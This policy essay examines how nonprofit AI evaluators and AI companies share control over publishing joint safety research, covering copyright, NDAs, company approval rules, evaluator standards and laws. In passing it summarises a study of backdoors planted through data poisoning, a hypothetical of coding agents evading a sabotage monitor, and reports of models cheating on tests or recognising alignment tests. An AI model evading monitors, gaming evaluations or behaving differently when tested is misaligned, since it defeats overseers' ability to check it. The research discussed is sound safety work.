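US copyright law gives the nonprofit more freedom to publish than publishing customs do. When people write a text together and intend to merge their contributions into a single work, they own it jointly. If they wrote it as part of their jobs, the law treats their employers as the authors, so a paper by METR and OpenAI staff would normally belong to METR and OpenAI. Either owner may publish the whole text, or let others publish it, without asking the other, as long as it shares any profits. They need each other's agreement only to sell the whole copyright or give someone exclusive rights.

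US copyright law would then let METR post the joint paper on its own website even if OpenAI objected. British law requires the consent of all the owners, which matters for evaluators in London, such as Apollo Research.

Copyright protects a paper's wording but not the facts in it, so a nonprofit could describe the results in its own words if no contract prevented it. The NDA that gave the nonprofit access usually does prevent it, because it still covers any results that aren't public.

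A contract can also replace joint ownership by transferring the nonprofit's share to the company, as some of OpenAI's agreements with testers appear to do. The nonprofit then needs the company's permission to post even the paragraphs it wrote.

These questions are much easier to settle before the work starts, because a side that dislikes the results has little reason to agree to terms for publishing them. The two sides can agree in advance on who will own the text, how long the company may take to approve it, and whether each may publish its own results if the authors fall out.

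### What readers can learn about control from joint papers

Joint papers usually list who did the work, but not who could have stopped publication. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how many malicious documents an attacker must slip into a model's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

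Of the paper's thirteen authors, four list the UK's AI Security Institute as their affiliation, six list the Alan Turing Institute, a British research charity, and three list Anthropic. One of the four core contributors and one of the four senior advisers are from Anthropic, and both addresses for correspondence are British government addresses. By these measures, Anthropic was a junior partner, but it could presumably still have blocked the paper by refusing its three employees approval to publish.

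Authors affiliated with Anthropic trained 72 models from scratch, while an author from the AI Security Institute ran most of the tests on public models. These included models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI lets customers fine-tune. If Anthropic had refused to approve the paper, the outside authors could probably have published the tests on public models. Those tests also found that the number of malicious documents matters more than their share of the data. But the outside authors would have lost the 72 models, which are the most convincing evidence because they cover a wide range of sizes.

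There is no sign that Anthropic objected, and it had little reason to, since the weakness affects any company that trains on text from the public web.

Affiliations can also mislead because people change jobs. In their October 2026 letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni recall that they started a cross-industry paper on monitoring models' chains of thought before any of them began their latest jobs at OpenAI, and that two of them were its lead authors. If a researcher joins a company while a paper is still under revision, the new employer's approval rules may start to apply to it, even though the work began outside the company.

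*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) has no company employees among its authors and is more explicit about who authorized publication. Researchers at METR and the research group Active Site wrote it with an independent researcher. They gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers, which suggests that the companies cooperated. In the group with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

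According to the paper, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorized publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board, and one was the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. The researchers consulted funders on parts of the design, but the funders had no authority over it.

The industry had a member on the board that authorized a study of its own products. Some review was needed, because publishing details of virus work can be dangerous. But the paper's section on oversight doesn't give the board's size or voting rule, so readers can't tell whether one member could have blocked publication.

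Still, Hong and colleagues disclosed this much in only a few sentences. Joint papers could do the same by stating which company office approved the text, on what grounds it could have refused, and what changes, if any, it requested.

### How internal approval has tightened

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarizes the report, lists a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for multiple approvals. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often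 had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing (reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

Six months is long enough for a newer model to replace the one a paper describes.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the scientists also said DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse, as well as research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind's reason for protecting a competitor is less obvious than its reason for protecting Google, though it may have wanted to avoid a public fight. A nonprofit working with DeepMind co-authors to compare the safety of several companies' models could face both kinds of restriction. DeepMind might treat a paper with outside authors differently, but no published rule guarantees this.

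OpenAI faced a similar complaint in December 2025. Four people told *WIRED* that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope.

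One of the two was the economist Tom Cunningham. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). He then went to work at METR (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*). If the complaint is accurate, outsiders would rarely see the effect on joint papers, because an employee who expects a refusal won't propose the project to a nonprofit.

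### What employees may tell their co-authors

Co-authors share rough drafts, odd results and half-formed explanations for months before they have a paper to submit. In autumn 2026, it became less clear how much of this unfinished work OpenAI's employees could safely share.

On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and it did not link the firings to METR or the incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the firings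 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that OpenAI had been developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang's case instead concerned access to an executive's email. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

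Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its specific reasons and the researchers want to defend their conduct. But the researchers' request makes sense either way. If the rules were clear, as OpenAI says, publishing them would reassure employees who follow them. If they weren't, a careful employee will now share less with a nonprofit co-author, and the nonprofit may never learn what the employee left out.

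Company co-authors may also be unable to support the nonprofit in public. In November 2026, DeepMind staff in London were objecting to contract terms that limit what they can say (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). The disputed clauses restrict criticism for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google says it doesn't apply them to former employees and has changed new hires' contracts, but researchers want it to change the old contracts too. If Google played down a joint paper's findings, an employee bound by such a clause could hardly contradict the company in an interview.

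### When the authors disagree

Suppose a nonprofit and a company test a system that monitors the company's coding agents. It catches 90 of 100 planted acts of sabotage when the agents don't know about the monitor, but only 40 of 100 when they do. The nonprofit's researchers want both figures in the abstract. The company's researchers want only the 90, because they think real agents will seldom know how the monitor works. This is a legitimate scientific disagreement, but the company also has an obvious interest in giving only the higher figure.

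The nonprofit could sign the joint paper and publish a companion essay in its own name. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who wrote a paper with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, later said publicly that companies had often not deployed internal safeguards. Outside authors can be blunter on their own than in a text that everyone has to sign. In the example, a companion essay works well if the joint paper includes the figure of 40 anywhere, even in an appendix, because the nonprofit can then discuss it at length. If the company keeps the figure out of the paper, the NDA probably prevents the nonprofit from using it in the essay. The nonprofit should therefore fight harder to get the figure into the paper than to get it into the abstract.

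Researchers can repeat the work on open-weight models, which anyone can download, without the company's approval, but the results may not apply to the company's own models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) re-examines a 2025 finding that a model can pick up a trait, such as an obsession with cats, by training on another model's number sequences. The original researchers had found the effect reliably in OpenAI models that they fine-tuned through the company's public interface. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that fine-tuning works, so the later paper concentrates on open-weight models. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. Outsiders can't check whether the same explanation holds for OpenAI's models, although it may well do so.

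A nonprofit that repeated the monitoring test might also find that the monitor catches 55 of 100 acts by a public agent that knows about the monitor. The company could reply that its own agents behave differently. Testing a rival company's agents would be a stronger answer, but that may get harder. Companies and evaluators have discussed barring staff embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

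The authors could ask outside experts to review a joint paper and publish the reviews alongside it, as Anthropic did with METR's review of its pilot sabotage report. This suits a dispute about emphasis, because a reviewer who has seen all the results can write that the abstract should have included a figure it left out. The company has to give the reviewers access to the data and let them publish, so it is best to arrange this before anyone knows the results.

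As a last resort, the nonprofit can in principle always withdraw its name, because journals don't let anyone list an author who rejects the final text. The threat gives the nonprofit some influence, since the company wanted an outside name on the paper partly for credibility.

Actually withdrawing is much less useful than threatening to. The company still has the data and may have the right to publish the text. Readers would then see an ordinary company paper with the 90 in its abstract, without knowing that the outside authors had left over the missing 40. If the NDA covers the dispute, the nonprofit can't tell them. It could negotiate in advance for the right to disclose that it withdrew, even without giving the reason. A company might resist this, because news of the withdrawal could harm it more than the missing figure would.

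## Standards and laws that would set publication rights

A nonprofit that wants the right to publish an unfavorable result, or to disclose that it left a joint paper, currently has to negotiate for it with each company separately. A shared standard could make that right a condition of every project, and a law could impose it on companies that refuse. Evaluators, companies and governments have produced documents since 2025 that might do this. Most of them cover who should test a model, how, and with what access, but few settle whether the company may block or change an unfavorable finding.

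### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organizations, planned to release a new standard for independent evaluations at its public launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*. METR helped launch the forum, and METR's *Careers* page lists the forum's standard, AEF-1, among the standards METR contributed to.

SecureBio, which also helped develop AEF-1, has published the practices it follows under the standard's headings:

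- Access: SecureBio asks for a snapshot as close as possible to the version the company will launch, and for one without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it states this in its public report.
- Conflicts of interest: It accepts money from some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but never money that depends on the results. Every public report discloses the funding or the lack of it.
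- Control of the analysis: SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up in its own reports.
- Methods and results: It publishes which tests it ran, with what settings, on which versions of the model and for how long.
- Sensitive information: The company sees the report in advance and may identify confidential business information for redaction. It has no authority to redact results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

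These are SecureBio's ways of meeting the standard, so AEF-1 may be looser. SecureBio also goes beyond the standard by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's, where public disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

SecureBio's redaction rule would let a company have its secrets removed from a report, but not embarrassing results. Suppose a model refuses only 40 of 100 dangerous requests because its filter misses one kind of question. The company could have the filter's design removed, but not the figure of 40. Under OpenAI's published approval clause and its definition of confidential information, the figure would be confidential if the model was unreleased.

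SecureBio tests OpenAI's models, so it must either have better contract terms than those in the published excerpts or depend on OpenAI's consent each time. Either way, the rule has held in at least one case, SecureBio's report on the faulty early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The rule still has gaps. It depends partly on the company's motive, and a company that wants to hide a bad result can usually offer a more respectable reason. It also covers redaction but not delay or outright refusal. And a practice that only the evaluator has adopted can't override a contract the evaluator has signed.

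METR helped write AEF-1, but in 2026 it still published reports that OpenAI or Anthropic could have blocked. That doesn't necessarily mean METR broke the standard, since neither company is known to have changed a conclusion. But supporting a standard evidently doesn't stop an evaluator from signing terms that would let a company defeat it.

A common standard could still help in negotiations. A nonprofit could tell a company that the standard doesn't allow nonprofits to accept a veto over publication, which is easier than explaining why it distrusts the company's lawyers. This works only if most good evaluators refuse the same terms, because otherwise the company can go to one that accepts them.

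### METR's terms as a standard

METR has principles for its work with AI companies, but its contracts better show what a nonprofit can get from them. Its best disclosed terms come from the spring pilot and the November assessment at Anthropic.

Together these terms make a fairly good model clause. The company can protect its confidential information, the nonprofit controls its own conclusions, and readers learn whether something important is missing. But METR negotiated these terms, and a smaller nonprofit might not be able to get them.

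METR is stricter than SecureBio about money because it takes none from AI companies, even to cover costs. It does take some government money. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the EU's AI Office develop methods for assessing loss-of-control risks, and the UK's AI Security Institute also funds it. As a matter of policy, METR aims to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. SecureBio's approach is also defensible, since a test costs money regardless of the result. But even if a nonprofit refuses payment, a company that can block publication still has influence.

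### The companies' documents

The Frontier Model Forum describes its members' practices in its August 2025 report on third-party assessments but doesn't present them as rules. It distinguishes assessors who check a company's own tests, those who use different methods, and those who add expertise or staff to the company's internal work.

Few people would expect a public report from a biologist who helps a company design an internal test, since the biologist is acting roughly as a consultant. Publication rights matter much more when an assessor confirms that a model is safe, because the company will want to quote the result. The forum classes both as third-party assessment, and it allows that sufficiently independent company staff might do some of the open-ended testing. A company could therefore report that it had used third-party assessments even if nobody involved was free to publish.

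The forum wants assessors to judge independently and report their results comprehensively. It also wants companies to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and assessors to maintain confidentiality agreements. It doesn't propose a rule on who may publish, and it leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work. Without a right to publish, an independent assessor who finds that a model is dangerous can tell the company but has to rely on it to inform everyone else.

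In OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company concentrates on what a good report should contain. It wants evaluators to explain:

- what claim they were testing
- which model, tools and safeguards they used
- how much time and computing they allowed
- how they tried to bring out the model's abilities
- how they checked for problems such as cheating or deliberate underperformance

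OpenAI's examples show why this is good advice, because readers who saw only the headline results would be badly misled. METR's tests of GPT-5.4 first suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 still answered correctly when good scores might have blocked its deployment, but in 52% of those samples it also found moderate or stronger signs that the model had identified the task as an alignment test.

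OpenAI wants all this detail "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". It doesn't say who should judge those concerns, and it doesn't mention its own right to approve publications, which covers much of what it recommends in the playbook. OpenAI hopes its recommendations will inform national and international standards. A standards body that copied them would get better reports, but only of the findings that companies let evaluators publish.

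In the playbook, OpenAI also asks evaluators measuring its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding tool. This is sensible, because a model tested without proper tools can look weaker than it is. The request doesn't conflict with SecureBio's control over its methods as long as SecureBio can add its own tests and report any differences between those results and the baseline.

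### Deeper audits and official guidance

In January 2026, a group of researchers proposed a system of frontier AI auditing. Auditors would get deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security. The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor.

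The researchers argue that public transparency isn't enough, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Cotra would put more weight on publishing the evidence, since experts in this field may interpret it differently. Both can be partly right, because an auditor can check records that no company would post online, and outside scientists can catch mistakes in reasoning that the auditor missed.

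The levels would show how thoroughly an auditor had checked. METR took much of Anthropic's information on trust in 2025, and a higher level should leave less room for that. But a level alone doesn't determine who controls publication, so an auditor with continuous access could still need the company's permission to publish a bad result. Readers would trust the published audits more but still wouldn't know about the unpublished ones. A label such as "AAL-3" would be more useful with a second label for the publication terms.

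Governments have mostly offered guidance to evaluators. NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union, issued a best-practice document in July that called third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says evaluators should state explicitly what they are testing for and which kind of user the test represents. The UK AI Security Institute summarizes this as a case for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would withhold dangerous datasets or methods for bypassing safeguards, to prevent misuse and to keep test questions out of training data.

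Those are reasons to withhold a method or dataset. They wouldn't justify hiding a poor result just because it embarrasses a company. But guidance of this kind can't release a nonprofit from an NDA.

### The EU's 30-day limit

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a right to publish. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the Safety & Security Chapter, and Meta refused.

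Under that chapter, a signatory gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model it has put on the market. They also get the model's chain of thought, if there is one, and a version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not retaliate, legally or technically, against them for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must follow certain rules, such as using the signatory's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities and not deliberately disrupting the service.

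That procedure must include a deadline. The company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase a serious risk. By comparison, OpenAI's published approval clause has no deadline.

This is much better than a promise to review only for confidentiality, because the company can't keep extending the delay by objecting to another sentence. The exception for serious risks could be a problem, since the most alarming findings are also the ones most likely to help an attacker. Still, a company would have to explain why the longer delay was exceptional.

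The limit applies to evaluators who study models already on the market, so it doesn't help a nonprofit that finds a fault in a snapshot the company never releases. Models that are similar to, and at least as safe as, ones the company has already assessed are also exempt. If a company broke its promise, the nonprofit could complain to the AI Office, but it probably couldn't sue on the basis of the Code alone, because it isn't a party to it.

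The chapter has different rules for testing before release. Companies must involve qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe or they have looked for evaluators and found none. The company then includes any available outside reports in the model report it sends to the AI Office. It must do so while respecting existing confidentiality obligations and letting the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

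Those two conditions can conflict. If the evaluator's contract has an approval clause, the company can cite it as an existing obligation, even though the company wrote it. So before release, the chapter seems to leave the evaluator with roughly the rights it negotiated. The AI Office could fix this by not counting evaluators as independent if the company can veto their conclusions.

The public sees less than the AI Office does. *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists external evaluations among the contents of the full model report, but companies publish only a high-level summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information. An unfavorable outside finding might therefore reach a regulator but never reach other researchers. That is better than nobody outside the company seeing it, but it doesn't let anyone else check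 the evaluator's work.

The Code is also vague about access, which it says must be "appropriate". Researchers have proposed a set of access levels to make this requirement more precise, because companies usually give outside evaluators limited information and time. A right to publish is of little use to an evaluator who had only two days to test a model through a chat window.

### Disclosure in California, auditors in Washington

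California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety, but they must generally say what kind of information they redacted and why.

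None of this gives an evaluator a right to publish or even to be consulted, since a company can comply by reporting that it involved nobody. The law does forbid a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. A company could face a penalty if it told the public that outsiders had found no serious danger when they had found one. But the state would need to find out, and the law's whistleblower protection probably doesn't cover the evaluator's staff.

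The White House accord of September 2026 is an even weaker source of publication rights, although it may lead to many more outside assessments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plan has four points and continues a self-regulatory approach. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are also supposed to form safety teams by then, adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

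A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditor doesn't have to finish by any set date, and none of the deadlines requires anyone to publish the auditor's report, so the findings could go only to the board committee.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs the audit firm Schellman, argues that the accord also does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Schellman sells this kind of work and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism seems right. Desai wants assessors to be free to report unfavorable findings, and wants reports to disclose their scope and limits.

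Professional standards alone wouldn't make those reports public. Businesses often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how they protect data, but they typically show it only to customers who sign an NDA. Securities laws, by contrast, require listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion with their accounts, and the company can't rewrite it. If the White House wants AI audits to inform the public, it will need a similar law that requires companies to publish the auditor's opinion unaltered, not just to hire an auditor.

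### How the documents compare

"Consultation" in the table means an outsider can give its findings to the company but has no right under the document to make them public.

| Document | What the outsider gets | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Control of its own report, if its contract allows this | Mark confidential business information |
| METR's best contract terms | A right to publish conclusions | Redact non-public facts |
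| Frontier Model Forum report | Consultation | Anything the contract allows |
| OpenAI's playbook | Consultation | Anything the contract allows |
| Proposed assurance levels | Deeper access; the level doesn't settle publication | Depends on the audit's terms |
| EU Code, models on the market | In effect, a right to publish | Delay for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |
| EU Code, tests before release | Consultation; the AI Office receives available reports | Rely on existing confidentiality duties |
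| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Choose not to involve outsiders, and disclose that |
| White House accord | Consultation, through a promise to hire an auditor | Keep the report private, as far as the deadlines go |

No document in the table gives an outsider a firm right to publish a bad finding about an unreleased model over the company's objection. The two rows with a real right to publish both fall short of this. METR's terms, which can cover unreleased models and internal information, apply only if a company agrees to them. The EU's limit applies to every company that signed, but only once a model is on the market.

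### Would companies share less?

The best argument against firm publication rights is that companies would respond by giving evaluators less access. Companies have no general duty to show a nonprofit their models' raw chains of thought or their internal forecasts. A company that can't control the report might instead offer a shorter test of a nearly finished model, so everyone would learn less.

Some of the evidence supports this. OpenAI began requiring approval of METR's reports when it started sharing more sensitive information, and METR's freest terms at Anthropic came with the heaviest known redactions. Anthropic's refusals to submit models to the UK's AI Security Institute show that companies sometimes withhold access, whatever the reason.

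But companies have also accepted less control over publication without cutting off evaluators' access, as the four companies in METR's spring pilot did. SecureBio published its own reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra to test.

Criticism hasn't ended METR's access either. In its May review of Anthropic's report on automated research, METR (2026) also objected that the argument missed the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR has since listed three more assessments of Anthropic's models or risk reports, and Anthropic gave it employee-like access for one project. Because Anthropic had a veto over the May review, this shows that the company could tolerate criticism, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have agreed to a contract without a veto.

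The favorable cases come from companies that chose to take part when they had reason to look cooperative. Companies in the pilot could leave without a public announcement, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them. A company might behave differently if its results were much worse or its contract lacked these protections.

Even if firm publication rights did reduce access, readers could still get better evidence. In the earlier illustration, where the company could soften half of the bad reports, a clean report was only about 1.6 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. Suppose the nonprofit can publish freely, but the company shares so much less that the test catches only 50% of dangerous models instead of 80%, with false alarms still at 10%. A clean report is then 1.8 times as likely for a safe model (90% against 50%), which is slightly better evidence. The catch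 rate would have to fall to about 43% before that advantage disappeared.

The answer changes if interference is rare. If the company softens only one bad report in ten, a clean report is 3.25 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Readers then learn less under free publication if its tests catch fewer than about 72% of unsafe models. The known record of OpenAI and Anthropic looks more like this case, though it includes only published reports. The calculation also omits what the company learns from a deep test, which can lead it to fix the model even if the result stays secret.

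So the objection is strongest against a right to publish everything. If METR could have published Anthropic's internal data on computing power, Anthropic would have been foolish to share it. The objection is much weaker against a right to publish a general conclusion, or to disclose that the company redacted something important or refused permission. These rights would expose few trade secrets. They would mainly limit a company's ability to hide bad news, and if a company would withdraw access over that, its earlier favorable reports deserve less trust too.

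A law would also weaken the objection by giving every evaluator the same right to publish. Today, a company can avoid a nonprofit that insists on the right to publish by choosing one that accepts a veto. Under the law, the company would gain nothing by switching. It could still comply while showing every evaluator as little as possible, so the law would also need to set a minimum level of access.
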